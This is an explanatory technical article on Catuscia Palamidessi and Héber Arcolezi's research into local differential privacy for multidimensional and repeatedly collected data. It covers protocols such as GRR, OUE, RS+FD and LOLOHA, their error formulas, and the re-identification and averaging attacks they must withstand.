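# Catuscia Palamidessi's work on local differential privacy for multidimensional data

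## How frequencies are estimated from randomised answers

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a privacy guarantee for people who do not trust whoever collects their data. Each person's device randomises the true answer before sending it, so a single report reveals little about its sender. The noise mostly averages out over many thousands of reports, so the collector can still estimate what share of the population holds each answer. The idea goes back to randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Google, Apple and Microsoft have since built LDP into Chrome, Apple's operating systems and Windows 10.

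Most research on this kind of frequency estimation deals with one question that each person answers once. Catuscia Palamidessi, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria and at École Polytechnique, has studied cases where a collector asks several questions or asks the same one repeatedly. Her main collaborator was Héber Arcolezi, then at the same two institutions. The European Research Council supported the work through its HYPATIA project.

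Some of the methods predate Palamidessi's collaboration with Arcolezi. Arcolezi, Jean-François Couchot, Bechara Al Bouna and Xiaokui Xiao introduced RS+FD, which hides one randomised answer among fake ones, in *Random Sampling Plus Fake Data* (2021). They also optimised the protocols for repeated collection in *Improving the utility of locally differentially private protocols* (2021). Palamidessi co-authored *Multi-Freq-LDPy* (2022), which presents the group's software. With Arcolezi, Sébastien Gambs and Couchot, she wrote *On the Risks of Collecting Multidimensional Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (2023), which describes attacks on the existing ways of collecting several answers and proposes a fix. She also co-authored the 2023 work on LOLOHA, a protocol for repeated collection, and on the iterative Bayesian update, another way to estimate the frequencies.

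### The guarantee

A randomising procedure M satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two true values v₁ and v₂ and any possible report y,

Pr[M(v₁) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(v₂) = y].

The parameter ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 1, no report is more than 2.72 times as likely under one true value as under another, so a collector who thought two values equally likely before seeing a report cannot then favour one over the other by odds of more than 2.72 to 1. A smaller ε tightens the bound and requires more noise. The definition does not depend on the collector's background knowledge or honesty.

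Anything the collector computes from a report without going back to the true value still satisfies ε-LDP, a property called immunity to post-processing. If a person sends several reports about the same data, with budgets ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the reports together satisfy LDP with the sum of those budgets. Under this rule, called sequential composition, asking more questions requires either a larger total budget, which weakens the privacy guarantee, or more noise in each answer.

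### One question, asked once

Generalized randomized response (GRR) is the simplest protocol. Suppose a question has k possible answers. The user's device reports the true one with probability

p = e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1)

and otherwise picks one of the remaining k − 1 at random, so that each particular wrong answer has probability

q = 1 / (e^ε + k − 1).

The ratio p/q equals e^ε, the largest value the privacy guarantee allows. With four possible answers and ε = 1, p is 0.475 and q is 0.175, so the device reports a false answer slightly more than half the time.

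The collector now has to undo the lying. Say 10,000 people respond and 1,000 of them hold the value v. About 475 of those 1,000 report v, and so do about 1,574 of the other 9,000, by chance. The collector therefore counts some 2,049 reports of v, twice the true number. In general, if a share f of n people hold v, the expected count is nfp + n(1 − f)q. Solving for f gives the estimator, where C is the observed count:

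f̂ = (C − nq) / (n(p − q)).

Here the formula gives (2,049 − 1,749) / 3,005, or about 0.10, which is the correct value. This method is called matrix inversion (MI) because the formula inverts the table that lists the probability of each report for each true value.

Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017), in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, proved that the estimator is unbiased and derived its variance:

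q(1 − q) / (n(p − q)²) + f(1 − p − q) / (n(p − q)).

For a rare value, f is close to zero and the second term is negligible. For GRR this leaves (e^ε + k − 2) / (n(e^ε − 1)²), which is 1.60/n in the example. Because the estimator is unbiased, its variance is also its mean squared error. With 10,000 people the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, which is tolerable for an answer that 10% of them give but rather poor for one that 1% give. For a value that nobody holds, the estimate is negative about half the time. The collector may clip negative estimates to zero without weakening privacy, because clipping is post-processing.

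GRR's weakness is the k in the numerator. With 1,024 possible answers and ε = 1, a device reports the true answer about once in 380 times. The other common protocols avoid this by sending something other than a single answer. The estimator stays the same, except that C now counts the reports compatible with v, p is the probability that someone who holds v sends such a report, and q is the probability that someone who does not hold v sends one.

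Unary encoding writes the answer as a row of k bits, with a 1 in the position of the true value and 0s elsewhere, and flips each bit independently at random. In the symmetric version (SUE), the one-time form of Google's RAPPOR, each bit keeps its value with probability e^(ε/2) / (e^(ε/2) + 1). Wang and colleagues noticed that 1s and 0s should be treated differently, because a row has a single 1 and many 0s, and for a rare value nearly all the error comes from 0s that flip. Their optimised version (OUE) keeps the 1 with probability only one half so that, for the same ε, it can flip each 0 less often, with probability 1/(e^ε + 1).

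Local hashing keeps the message short. Each user draws a random hash function that maps the k answers into g cells, applies GRR to the cell containing the true answer, and sends the result with the hash function. Increasing g loses less information in the hashing but more in the randomising. The best compromise is g = e^ε + 1, or in practice a whole number near it, and Wang and colleagues named local hashing with this choice OLH. It has the same p, q and error as OUE.

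In subset selection, the device sends a set of ω answers that is more likely to include the true answer than any other particular answer. The best value of ω is about k / (e^ε + 1).

The table gives n times the variance for a rare value at ε = 1. It uses the formulas of Wang and colleagues, except for subset selection, where it uses those in *Strict Optimality of Frequency and Distribution Estimation Under Local Differential Privacy* (Pan, 2026).

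| Protocol | What the user sends | k = 4 | k = 32 | k = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRR | one answer | 1.60 | 11.08 | 347.07 |
| SUE | k bits | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.92 |
| OUE | k bits | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| OLH | a hash function and one cell | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |
| Subset selection | a set of ω answers | 1.60 | 3.40 | 3.67 |

GRR is more accurate than OUE and OLH as long as k < 3e^ε + 2, which means up to ten answers at ε = 1 and up to 165 at ε = 4. Beyond that point, the choice between OUE and OLH depends on message size and computation, since they are equally accurate. OUE's messages grow with k. OLH's stay short, but the collector has to check whether the hash matches for every user and every possible answer, which takes about a billion evaluations for a million users and 1,024 answers. Cormode, Maddock and Maple (2021), in *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy [Experiments,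 Analysis and Benchmarks]* single out this slowness as OLH's limitation. They address it by having users draw from a small fixed pool of hash functions. This weakens the theoretical accuracy guarantee, though in their experiments even a small pool came close to OLH.

Is there anything left to gain in accuracy? Very little. In March 2026 Pan, who works at Google, proved an exact lower bound on the squared error summed over all k answers, and showed that subset selection already attains it when the best set size is a whole number. When k ≥ e^ε + 1 the bound is

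(k − 1)[4ke^ε − (e^ε + 1)²] / (nk(e^ε − 1)²).

For four answers at ε = 1, the bound is 7.54/n and GRR's error is 7.56/n. The two are close because the best set size is 1.08, and subset selection with sets of size one is GRR. For 100 answers, the bound is about 360/n, and OUE's error of 369/n is within 3% of it. Pan also describes a form of local hashing with a more carefully built family of hash functions. Its error for 100 answers is within 0.09% of the bound, and its messages are still short. The proof covers only unbiased estimators, and a biased one, such as the iterative Bayesian update, can have an error below the bound.

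So recent work has turned to the other drawbacks, such as message length and vulnerability to guessing attacks. *Private Frequency Estimation Via Residue Number Systems* (Arcolezi, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, represents an answer by its remainders after division by several numbers with no common factor. For example, answer number 17 leaves remainder 2 on division by 5 and remainder 3 on division by 7. The device picks one divisor at random and reports only that remainder, randomised by subset selection with the whole privacy budget. The collector then estimates the frequencies by weighted least squares. In the experiments, the mean squared error never exceeded about 1.3 times that of subset selection, though the proved guarantee is looser, allowing a factor of up to ten. Messages are shorter than subset selection's, and an attacker who tries to guess a person's answer from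 one report succeeds less often than with any other protocol in the comparison.

### Several questions at once

Each person now holds d answers instead of one. In *On the Risks* and the related papers, the collector wants to estimate a separate histogram for each attribute, such as the share of people in each age group and the share in each region. Estimating the joint distribution, which would give the share of each age group within each region, is a different task with its own literature.

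The obvious method is budget splitting (SPL), in which the user reports all d answers, each with budget ε/d. By sequential composition, the whole message satisfies ε-LDP. With attribute sampling (SMP), the user picks one attribute at random, reports that answer with the full ε, and tells the collector which attribute it is. The pick does not depend on the user's data, so it uses no budget. The drawback is that only about n/d users report on each attribute.

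Take three attributes with four possible answers each, ε = 1 and GRR, and consider a rare value. Under SPL each answer has a budget of 1/3, and e^(1/3) = 1.3956:

variance = (1.3956 + 4 − 2) / (n × 0.3956²) = 3.3956 / (0.1565n) ≈ 21.7/n.

Under SMP the budget stays at 1, with e = 2.7183, but only a third of the people report:

variance = 3 × (2.7183 + 4 − 2) / (n × 1.7183²) = 3 × 4.7183 / (2.9525n) ≈ 4.8/n.

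Sampling gives a variance about 4.5 times lower than splitting does. With 10,000 people, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points instead of 4.7, and splitting would need about 45,000 people to match that. Sampling loses two thirds of the people, which triples the variance, whereas splitting loses two thirds of the budget, which multiplies it by 13.6. For small budgets the variance grows roughly as 1/ε², so splitting multiplies it by about d² and sampling by d.

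A compromise between the two methods is to sample two attributes and give each half the budget. In the example, that yields 13.0/n, which is worse than sampling one. Arcolezi and colleagues proved that with GRR, SUE or OUE, the rare-value variance always rises with each extra attribute a user reports. Wang, Xiao and colleagues had already used sampling for records that mix numbers and categories in *Collecting and Analyzing Multidimensional Data with Local Differential Privacy* (2019).

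Their rule differs in the number of attributes each user reports. It samples ε/2.5 attributes, rounded down, with a minimum of one and a maximum of d, so a user with enough attributes reports more than one when ε is at least 5. The benefit doesn't appear in the rare-value formula, which omits the error from collecting each attribute from only some users. That error is zero for a value nobody holds but matters for a common one. If a quarter of the population holds the value, the full variances at ε = 1 are about 23.0/n for splitting and 6.0/n for sampling, so sampling is much more accurate. At ε = 10 they are about 0.06/n and 0.38/n, and splitting is more accurate. But a budget of 10 permits odds of 22,000 to 1 and offers hardly any privacy. Sampling is more accurate at the budgets where LDP gives people meaningful protection.

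Sampling is less clearly the better choice for the people who answer. Both splitting and sampling satisfy ε-LDP for the message as a whole, but they distribute the protection differently. If all four answers are equally likely beforehand, a collector who takes each GRR report at face value is right 32% of the time under splitting and 48% of the time under sampling, against 25% for a blind guess. Under sampling, the collector also learns which question each person answered. *Random Sampling Plus Fake Data* raises this as a matter of fairness, because one person's device may pick gender while another's picks an HIV diagnosis, a much more sensitive answer that then gets the weaker protection.

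## Collecting several attributes without exposing users

Attribute sampling exposes users more when a collector runs several surveys. Someone who reports an age in one survey, an occupation in the next and a marital status in a third has given the collector a partial profile, even though the device randomised every answer. In *On the Risks*, Arcolezi and colleagues measured how often an observer could match such a profile to the right person.

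### Guessing, profiling and matching

The observer may be the collector, someone who intercepts the messages, or an analyst who later receives the data. Each report contains a pseudonym, the name of the sampled attribute and a randomised value.

The observer starts by guessing the true value behind each report. The best guess is the reported value under GRR, a random member of the reported set under subset selection, and a random value among those that fall in the reported cell under local hashing. Under unary encoding, the observer picks one of the positions that hold a 1, or any position if there are none.

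If every survey draws a new attribute from each person, the chance of getting the whole profile right is the product of the separate chances. Take three attributes with 74, 7 and 16 possible answers, the sizes of age, type of employer and education in the Adult census dataset. With GRR at ε = 1, the product is

0.036 × 0.312 × 0.153 ≈ 0.0017,

or about 0.17%, against 0.012% for a blind guess. At ε = 8 it is

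0.976 × 0.998 × 0.995 ≈ 0.97.

So at a privacy budget within the range that companies use, three surveys reveal almost the entire profile. This is consistent with the LDP guarantee because, by sequential composition, three surveys at ε = 8 use a total budget of 24, which guarantees almost no privacy.

OUE and OLH protect users much better. OUE changes the true 1 to a 0 half the time, and OLH reports a wrong cell equally often, so the observer can guess an answer correctly at most about half the time, however large the privacy budget. The chance of guessing all three answers correctly is therefore at most about 13%.

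Arcolezi and Gambs (2025), in *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols*, tune protocols to limit the attacker's guessing rate as well as the error. Their versions of four protocols, including subset selection, OUE and OLH, cut the attacker's success substantially while keeping the error competitive. In particular cases, though, the error can rise sharply. With 16 possible answers and ε = 4, the most accurate form of subset selection sends a single answer, and an attacker guesses correctly 78% of the time. By their formulas, sending two answers lowers this to 44% but multiplies the squared error by about 4.4.

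To identify the person behind a profile, the attacker needs a second dataset that contains identities. The matching algorithm counts the attributes on which the guessed profile differs from each known record, and returns the closest record or the closest ten. Arcolezi and colleagues tested this on the Adult dataset, with 45,222 people and ten attributes. They simulated five surveys, each covering five to ten attributes, and gave the attacker the full dataset as background knowledge. They varied the privacy budget per survey from 1 to 10.

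With GRR, the correct person was the top match in up to about 10% of cases and among the top ten in up to about 33%. SUE exposed users nearly as much, placing the correct person in the top ten in about 28% of cases. With OUE or OLH, the figures were about 1% for the top match and 5% for the top ten. Random guessing would put the correct person in the top ten 0.02% of the time.

These figures are close to the worst case because the attacker's reference data were the same records being collected. When the attacker knew only a random subset of the attributes, the attack's success rate fell by about half. It fell by about 40% when users sampled attributes with replacement and repeated their earlier report if the same attribute came up again. In the three-attribute example, three draws with replacement have a 6/27 chance of covering all three attributes, so the 97% falls to about 22%.

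Arcolezi and colleagues also tried a looser guarantee that Takao Murakami and Kenta Takahashi had designed to limit re-identification. It increased the risk of re-identification, because it allows users to send attributes with few possible answers without randomisation.

### Hiding the real answer among fake ones

RS+FD removes the label that makes profiling easy. The device still picks one attribute at random and randomises the true answer, but it fills in the other d − 1 attributes with fake values drawn uniformly. The collector receives a complete record and doesn't know which entry is real. On the theory that this uncertainty itself protects people, Arcolezi, Couchot, Al Bouna and Xiao gave the real answer a larger budget:

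ε′ = ln(d(e^ε − 1) + 1).

For three attributes and ε = 1, ε′ is 1.82. For ten attributes it is 2.90.

The collector has to subtract two kinds of noise. Only a share 1/d of the reports on an attribute are real, and the rest follow the known distribution of the fake values. With GRR the estimator is

f̂(v) = [dC(v) − n(q + (d − 1)f̃(v))] / (n(p − q)),

where C(v) is the number of reports of v, f̃(v) is the probability that a fake value equals v, and p and q now use ε′. In RS+FD, f̃(v) is simply 1/k. The variance is

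d²γ(1 − γ) / (n(p − q)²), with γ = [q + f(v)(p − q) + (d − 1)f̃(v)] / d.

For three attributes with four answers each and a nominal ε of 1, this comes to 4.6/n for a rare value, slightly below the 4.8/n of attribute sampling. In the experiments in *Random Sampling Plus Fake Data*, on six synthetic and four real datasets, the best RS+FD variants likewise had about the same error as attribute sampling, or less.

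An observer can often tell the real entry from the fakes. A uniform fake age is as likely to be 90 as 30, but real ages are not, so an implausible entry is probably fake. Arcolezi and colleagues trained a standard classifier, XGBoost, to pick out the sampled attribute. The simplest version of the attack needs no inside information. The attacker generates artificial people from the collector's estimated frequencies, runs RS+FD on them, records which attribute each one sampled, and trains the classifier on the result. On census data from Montana, with 10,336 people and 18 attributes, this worked better than training on half of the real users with their sampled attributes known.

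On the Montana data, a random guess is right 5.6% of the time, while the classifier reached about 25% with GRR. It did far better against a variant that produces its fake entries by applying unary encoding to rows of zeros. At ε = 10, it was right about half the time with OUE and nearly always with SUE, because a 0 rarely flips at that budget and the real row tends to be the only one that contains a 1. OUE protects users better here only because it erases the true 1 half the time.

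The classifier gained nothing against GRR on the Nursery dataset, where answers are spread almost evenly, because real and fake values look alike. The zero-row variant with SUE failed on that dataset too.

Hiding which attribute a user sampled makes profiling harder even when the attacker can sometimes identify it, because the attacker must guess both the attribute and its value correctly across repeated surveys. On the Adult dataset, the classifier identified the sampled attribute up to 40% of the time, yet with RS+FD and GRR the attacker's top match for a user was hardly better than a random guess.

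### Realistic fake data

RS+RFD, which Arcolezi and colleagues proposed in *On the Risks*, makes the fake values plausible. The collector sends devices a prior distribution for each attribute, for instance from last year's census, and the devices draw their fake values from it. The estimator is the one above, with the prior in place of f̃(v). It remains unbiased even if the prior is wrong, because the collector knows which distribution the devices used.

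The experiments tested good priors, which were the true frequencies with a little noise, and bad priors, which were arbitrary distributions. With good priors, the classifier did only slightly better than chance, and the error was consistently lower than with RS+FD. Among the bad priors, the skewed Zipf and exponential distributions still limited the classifier's success rate to about 8%, but random Dirichlet priors reduced it only slightly. Surprisingly, bad priors also generally lowered the error, though OUE improved little at larger privacy budgets.

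Arcolezi and colleagues suggest that realistic fake values contribute to the estimate, but that can't explain why inaccurate ones also help. A simpler explanation comes from the variance formula. With GRR, γ is the expected share of reports that name v. These shares sum to one over all possible answers, so the average of γ(1 − γ) is largest when the reports are spread evenly, which is roughly what uniform fake values achieve. A lopsided prior usually lowers the average error, whether or not it is accurate, but it raises the error for the answers it makes common.

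### Does the enlarged budget keep the promise?

The LDP guarantee covers any two true inputs, and here the input is a person's whole record. The original privacy argument for RS+FD treats choosing one attribute out of d as equivalent to sampling a fraction 1/d of the people in a central database, where a known theorem permits the larger budget ε′. The theorem works because a given person is probably left out of the sample. In RS+FD nobody is left out, because every device sends one real answer. If two people differ on every attribute, that answer distinguishes them whichever attribute the device picks.

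With three attributes of four possible answers each and a nominal ε of 1, GRR runs at ε′ = 1.82, with p = 0.672 and q = 0.109. A person whose true record matches a given report sends that report with probability p/16 = 0.0420, because GRR must keep the real answer and the two fake answers must match by chance. A person whose record shares none of the report's answers sends it with probability q/16 = 0.0068. The ratio of these probabilities is 6.15, whereas ε = 1 allows at most 2.72.

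For two people who differ on only one attribute, the worst ratio is (p + 2q)/3q, which is exactly 2.72. In general, with equal domains, the worst-case loss between people who differ on h attributes is

ln(1 + h(e^ε − 1)),

or 1, 1.49 and 1.82 for one, two and three attributes. RS+FD therefore keeps its promise for a change in a single answer and breaks it for whole records, where the true guarantee is ε′. The gap grows with d. One of the original test datasets has 33 attributes, and a nominal ε of ln 2, which should limit the odds to 2 to 1, allows 34 to 1.

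Unequal domains weaken even the single-answer guarantee. With domains of 74, 7 and 16, changing only the first answer can produce a privacy loss of 1.14 at a nominal ε of 1. Skewed priors can increase the loss further. Suppose an RS+RFD prior gives a diagnosis a probability of 1%, and the other two entries in the report each have a prior of 50%. Fake data seldom produce that diagnosis, so its appearance is strong evidence that the entry is real. With four possible answers per attribute, the loss from changing that one answer is 1.78, almost the full ε′. The classifier experiments don't show this because they measure average success, while LDP bounds the worst-case loss.

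Later work mostly repeats the sampling argument. *On the Risks* applies it to RS+RFD, and *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) restates it on the grounds that each attribute has its own, non-overlapping group of users. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (2023) describes an audit of whether RS+FD meets its claimed guarantee. The audit's attack guesses the value of a single attribute, but the violation described above appears when an observer considers the whole record. Even an audit that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

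The error comparisons with attribute sampling therefore need correcting. The table continues the example of three attributes with four answers each, using GRR and a rare value.

| Method | Budget per real answer | Loss if one answer differs | Loss if all differ | n × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting (SPL) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 21.7 |
| Sampling (SMP) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.8 |
| RS+FD as published | 1.82 | 1 | 1.82 | 4.6 |
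| RS+FD without the enlarged budget | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 17.4 |
| Sampling at the larger budget | 1.82 | 1.82 | 1.82 | 0.9 |

The published comparison holds for protecting single answers, at least for equal domains. But the definition requires protecting whole records, and by that standard RS+FD has between three and a half and five times the error of sampling. The extra error is the tradeoff for hiding which attribute was sampled. The re-identification results are unaffected, because the attacks were run against RS+FD with the enlarged budget already in place.

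### When one answer gives away another

The difference between protecting an answer and protecting a record matters more when attributes are correlated. In *The Hidden Cost of Correlation*, Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2025) used five mechanisms and four real datasets to study how much a randomised report on one attribute reveals about another.

They found that this leakage usually levels off as the budget grows. Suppose 80% of people with a disease take a drug, and 20% of everyone else does. Even an unrandomised answer about the drug can't shift the odds on the disease by more than a factor of 4. The leakage is also asymmetric. If 1% of people have the disease, an answer about the disease can shift the odds on the drug by a factor of about 15. Standard measures such as the Pearson coefficient, which is the same in both directions, therefore predict the leakage poorly. Worst cases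 were fairly rare in the data.

Correlation between answers can't raise the total leakage about any one answer above ε under splitting or sampling, because the guarantee already covers the whole record. RS+FD lacks this protection, so if one answer determines all the others, two people who differ on it differ on every answer, and the privacy loss for that answer rises from ε to ε′.

Collectors who set a separate budget for each attribute have to estimate the leakage, but they rarely know the true correlations. In *Dependency Triad*, Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2026) summarize each pair of attributes with three numbers, one each for small budgets, large budgets and sparse data. These give an upper bound on the leakage between the pair that allows for a stated uncertainty in the prior. Both papers add the pairwise figures to an attribute's own budget and present the sum as an upper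 bound on the attribute's total, but it isn't one in general. For example, if an answer is "yes" exactly when two independent coin flips disagree, the two flips together determine it even though neither alone reveals anything about it.

Correlation might also help the collector. In *Frequency Estimation of Correlated Multi-attribute Data under Local Differential Privacy*, Seeam, Zheng and Hu (2025) propose a method in which a small group of users, ideally about a tenth, first reports every attribute, splitting the privacy budget among them. Each remaining user's device randomises one answer with budget ε and derives the other entries from that randomised answer. Because the derivation is post-processing, ε holds for the whole record. At ε = 1 on the Nursery data, the method's error was more than 70% lower than that of RS+FD and RS+RFD.

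It is less clear that correlation explains the improvement. The method sets its copying probability from each attribute's separate histogram, which contains no information about correlation. For example, two unrelated coin flips have the same histograms as two identical ones. The error also fell to as little as a fifth of splitting's on a dataset with almost no correlation. The improvement may come from similarity between the histograms instead. The results also don't show whether the method beats attribute sampling, the more accurate of the two standard approaches, which Seeam and colleagues left out of the comparison because they require complete records.

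### What to use

For attribute sampling, Arcolezi and colleagues recommend using OUE or OLH, sampling with replacement, reusing earlier reports, and keeping the privacy budget at or below 1. The attack results support these recommendations, but even with a budget of 1 per survey, the total privacy loss grows when the surveys cover new attributes.

For collectors who want to hide the sampled attribute, they advise against fake data made from rows of zeros and recommend RS+RFD, even when no prior is available. Given the privacy calculation, however, a collector who promises ε for the whole record should amend that advice by randomising the real answer with ε instead of ε′ and accepting the larger error. This also caps the harm a skewed prior can do to people whose answers are rare under that prior.

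## Collecting the same attribute repeatedly

Collectors often gather the same data from the same people many times. Gürsoy notes in *Longitudinal attacks against iterative data collection with local differential privacy* (2024) that Apple gathers Safari data twice a day and Microsoft gathers Windows telemetry every six hours. An attribute such as a browser's home page rarely changes overnight. If the device adds fresh noise to an unchanged value each time, the collector can average the noise away.

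### Averaging out the noise

When GRR is used with four possible answers and ε = 1, just under half of all reports are true. After 30 reports from someone whose answer stays the same, the true answer has appeared about 14 times and each of the others about five times. Each report multiplies the odds of the reported answer against any other by e, so the odds of the true answer against any one alternative are typically about e⁹, or 8,000 to 1.

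Gürsoy built attacks of this kind on six protocols, including GRR, OUE, OLH and subset selection, and ran them on three datasets. At ε = 2 or 4, the attacker typically guessed fewer than 20% of people's values correctly from one report per person. With nine or eleven reports, the success rate could exceed 80%.

Under sequential composition, the total privacy loss of t such reports is at most tε. *Revealing the True Cost of Locally Differentially Private Protocols* compares this limit with the loss that an averaging attack achieved over 5 to 500 collections, and reports a substantial gap. Part of the gap comes from the measurement, because an audit with a million simulated trials can't measure a loss above about 12, while the limit for 250 collections at ε = 0.75 is 187.5. In that setting, every protocol with a pure ε guarantee except GRR had reached the audit's maximum. The limit is exact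 for GRR, because t reports that all name the same answer are e^(tε) times as likely if that answer is true as if any other is. But such a run is very unlikely when there are many possible answers.

### Storing the first noisy answer

Memoization prevents the collector from averaging out the noise over repeated reports. The first time a value occurs, the device randomises it with a budget ε∞ and stores the result, which it reuses whenever the value recurs. Repeated reports of that value can't reveal more than the stored result does.

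If RAPPOR sent the stored result unchanged, the collector would notice when someone's value changed, because the report would change too. The collector could also use the report to track that person, since a long row of random bits is nearly unique. RAPPOR therefore adds a second round of noise to the stored result, drawn afresh for every report. A smaller budget, ε₁, limits what a single report reveals, while ε∞ limits what any number of reports about one value reveal. For a yes-or-no question with ε∞ = 2 and ε₁ = 1, the worst-case loss is 1 after one report, 1.64 after two, 1.90 after three and 1.99 after five, and it never exceeds 2.

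The collector has to undo both rounds. If p₁ and q₁ are the probabilities for the stored round and p₂ and q₂ those for the fresh one, the estimator is

f̂ = [C − nq₁(p₂ − q₂) − nq₂] / [n(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂)].

In 2021, Arcolezi and colleagues looked for better pairs of rounds than RAPPOR's, which uses SUE twice. L-GRR uses GRR twice, while L-OSUE uses OUE for the stored round and SUE for the fresh one. For a single report, L-OSUE's two rounds together behave exactly like one round of OUE with budget ε₁, so the long-term protection does not reduce that report's accuracy.

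However, RAPPOR's long-run guarantee assumes that a person's value does not change, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (2020) explains. When the value does change, the device randomises and stores the new one separately, which adds another ε∞ to the privacy loss. For someone who takes all k possible values, the total loss can reach kε∞. With 360 values and ε∞ = 2, that is 720, which is too large to give meaningful protection. Arcolezi and colleagues acknowledged that L-GRR and L-OSUE have the same weakness.

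Microsoft's dBitFlipPM, from 2017, reduces the number of stored results. It groups the values into b buckets, and each device permanently picks some of the buckets at random. For each one, it reports a noisy bit indicating whether the current value lies in that bucket. A device that tracks one bucket needs only two stored results, one for "in" and one for "out", so its total loss is at most 2ε∞. But only about n/b people then report on any given bucket, and the error rises b-fold. Tracking every bucket gives accurate estimates, but each device's loss can again reach bε∞. dBitFlipPM also has no second round of noise, so devices send the stored bits unchanged.

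### How LOLOHA works

LOLOHA (longitudinal local hashing) limits the number of stored results without ignoring most of the buckets. Arcolezi and Carlos Pinzón, as joint first authors, presented it with Palamidessi and Gambs at the EDBT database conference in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The device draws a random hash function that maps the k possible values to g cells, and keeps this function permanently.
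2. At each collection, it finds the cell that contains the current value.
3. If the cell is new, the device applies GRR to it with budget ε∞ and stores the resulting cell. If the cell has come up before, the device looks up the stored result.
4. It applies GRR to the stored result again, with fresh noise, and sends the outcome.
5. For each value v, the collector counts the people whose report matches the cell of v under their own hash function, and corrects the count for both rounds of noise.

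The hash function has to stay fixed, because a new one each time would divide the values differently, and the collector could narrow down the true value by combining the divisions. With a fixed function, there are at most g stored results, so the total loss is at most gε∞, however large k is.

The budget for the fresh round is

ln[(e^(ε∞ + ε₁) − 1) / (e^(ε∞) − e^(ε₁))].

Suppose g = 2, ε∞ = 2 and ε₁ = 1. The stored round keeps the true cell with probability 0.881. The fresh round has a budget of 1.41 and keeps the stored cell with probability 0.803. The device sends the true cell if both rounds keep it or both flip it:

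0.881 × 0.803 + 0.119 × 0.197 = 0.73.

This equals e/(e + 1), exactly what a budget of 1 allows for two cells.

If 1,000 of 10,000 people hold v, about 731 of them send a matching cell. About half of the other 9,000 also do, because a random hash function puts any other value in the same cell as v half the time. The collector counts about 5,231 matches, subtracts the 5,000 expected by chance and divides by 10,000 × 0.231, which gives 0.10. This is the estimator above with q₁ replaced by 1/g.

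Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues offer two settings. BiLOLOHA fixes g at 2, which gives the lowest long-run privacy loss, and OLOLOHA uses the g that minimises the error. At ε∞ = 2 and ε₁ = 1, OLOLOHA's g is 3, so the choice matters little. At ε∞ = 5 and ε₁ = 3, its g is 17, which cuts the error to a fifth of BiLOLOHA's but raises the worst-case privacy loss from 10 to 85.

The table shows the results of the variance formulas for a question with 360 possible values. It uses ε∞ = 2, ε₁ = 1 for the protocols that have a fresh round, and one bucket per value for dBitFlipPM.

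| Protocol | Fresh noise each time | Worst-case total loss | n × variance, rare value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPPOR | yes | 720 | 3.92 |
| L-OSUE | yes | 720 | 3.68 |
| L-GRR | yes | 720 | about 126,000 |
| dBitFlipPM, all bits | no | 720 | 0.92 |
| dBitFlipPM, one bit | no | 4 | 331 |
| OLOLOHA (g = 3) | yes | 6 | 4.20 |
| BiLOLOHA (g = 2) | yes | 4 | 4.68 |

BiLOLOHA has 27% more error than L-OSUE on any one day, but a far smaller bound on the long-run privacy loss. The relative difference in error is larger when a collector averages the daily estimates of a population that isn't changing. Averaging removes the fresh noise but not the stored noise, which leaves an error of 1.72/n for BiLOLOHA and 0.72/n for L-OSUE.

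Some of OLOLOHA's error is avoidable. The formula for the fresh round is exact for two cells, but with more cells it omits reports that reach the collector through a cell other than the two being compared. These reports are equally likely under both cells, so they make the two harder to tell apart. With three cells and a nominal ε₁ of 1, the actual ε₁ is 0.95. The formula therefore preserves the privacy guarantee but adds more noise than necessary. Exact calibration would lower OLOLOHA's error from 4.20/n to 3.77/n.

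L-GRR uses the same formula with all k values in place of the g cells, and the slack is so large that exact calibration would cut its error in the table from about 126,000/n to 122/n. That is still far too high for a question with 360 answers, so the usual advice against L-GRR for large domains holds, but its errors in published comparisons are much larger than they need to be.

### What the guarantee leaves out

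The bound gε∞ does not limit everything that a sequence of reports reveals. Ordinary LDP for a whole sequence would require any two histories to look similar, including a constant one and one that alternates daily between two values. The LOLOHA paper contains a theorem that no protocol can meet this requirement indefinitely with a fixed ε. This is because a finite ε caps the total information a person can ever disclose, while useful reports keep disclosing more.

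In the running example, suppose someone alternates between two values in different cells, and the reports happen to alternate in step. Each further pair of reports adds 1.41 to the privacy loss relative to a constant history, so after 80 collections the loss is about 56, although gε∞ is only 4. An exact run like this is rare, but a collector can notice that someone's weekends differ from their weekdays without one.

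Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues therefore adopted a weaker guarantee, longitudinal LDP on users' values. *Locally Differentially Private Applications with Longitudinal Data* (Marreiras Neto, Duarte Neto and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definition, in which a person takes each of the k values once, shuffles them and runs the protocol on the shuffled list, and the output must satisfy ε-LDP. Read literally, the definition is met by every protocol, because a randomly shuffled list of all k values has the same distribution whatever order it started in. The bounds kε∞ and gε∞ make more sense as the combined privacy loss from all the stored results a person may accumulate, regardless of when or how often the device uses each.

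This does not protect the timing of changes. A collector who monitors calorie intake might not learn what someone eats, but could still see when that person started a diet. LOLOHA hides some changes. With two cells, a change from one random value to another stays within the same cell half the time and doesn't affect the reports. In the example, the two stored results are also identical for about 21% of people, so their reports reveal no changes at all. For everyone else, the fresh noise obscures brief changes but not lasting ones.

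### The experiments

Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues simulated repeated collection on four datasets. In the synthetic one, 10,000 people each held one of 360 values and had a 25% chance of changing it at each of 120 collections. Another used weekly working hours from the Adult census data over 260 collections, and the remaining two used other US census records over 80 collections each. On all four, LOLOHA's error was close to L-OSUE's.

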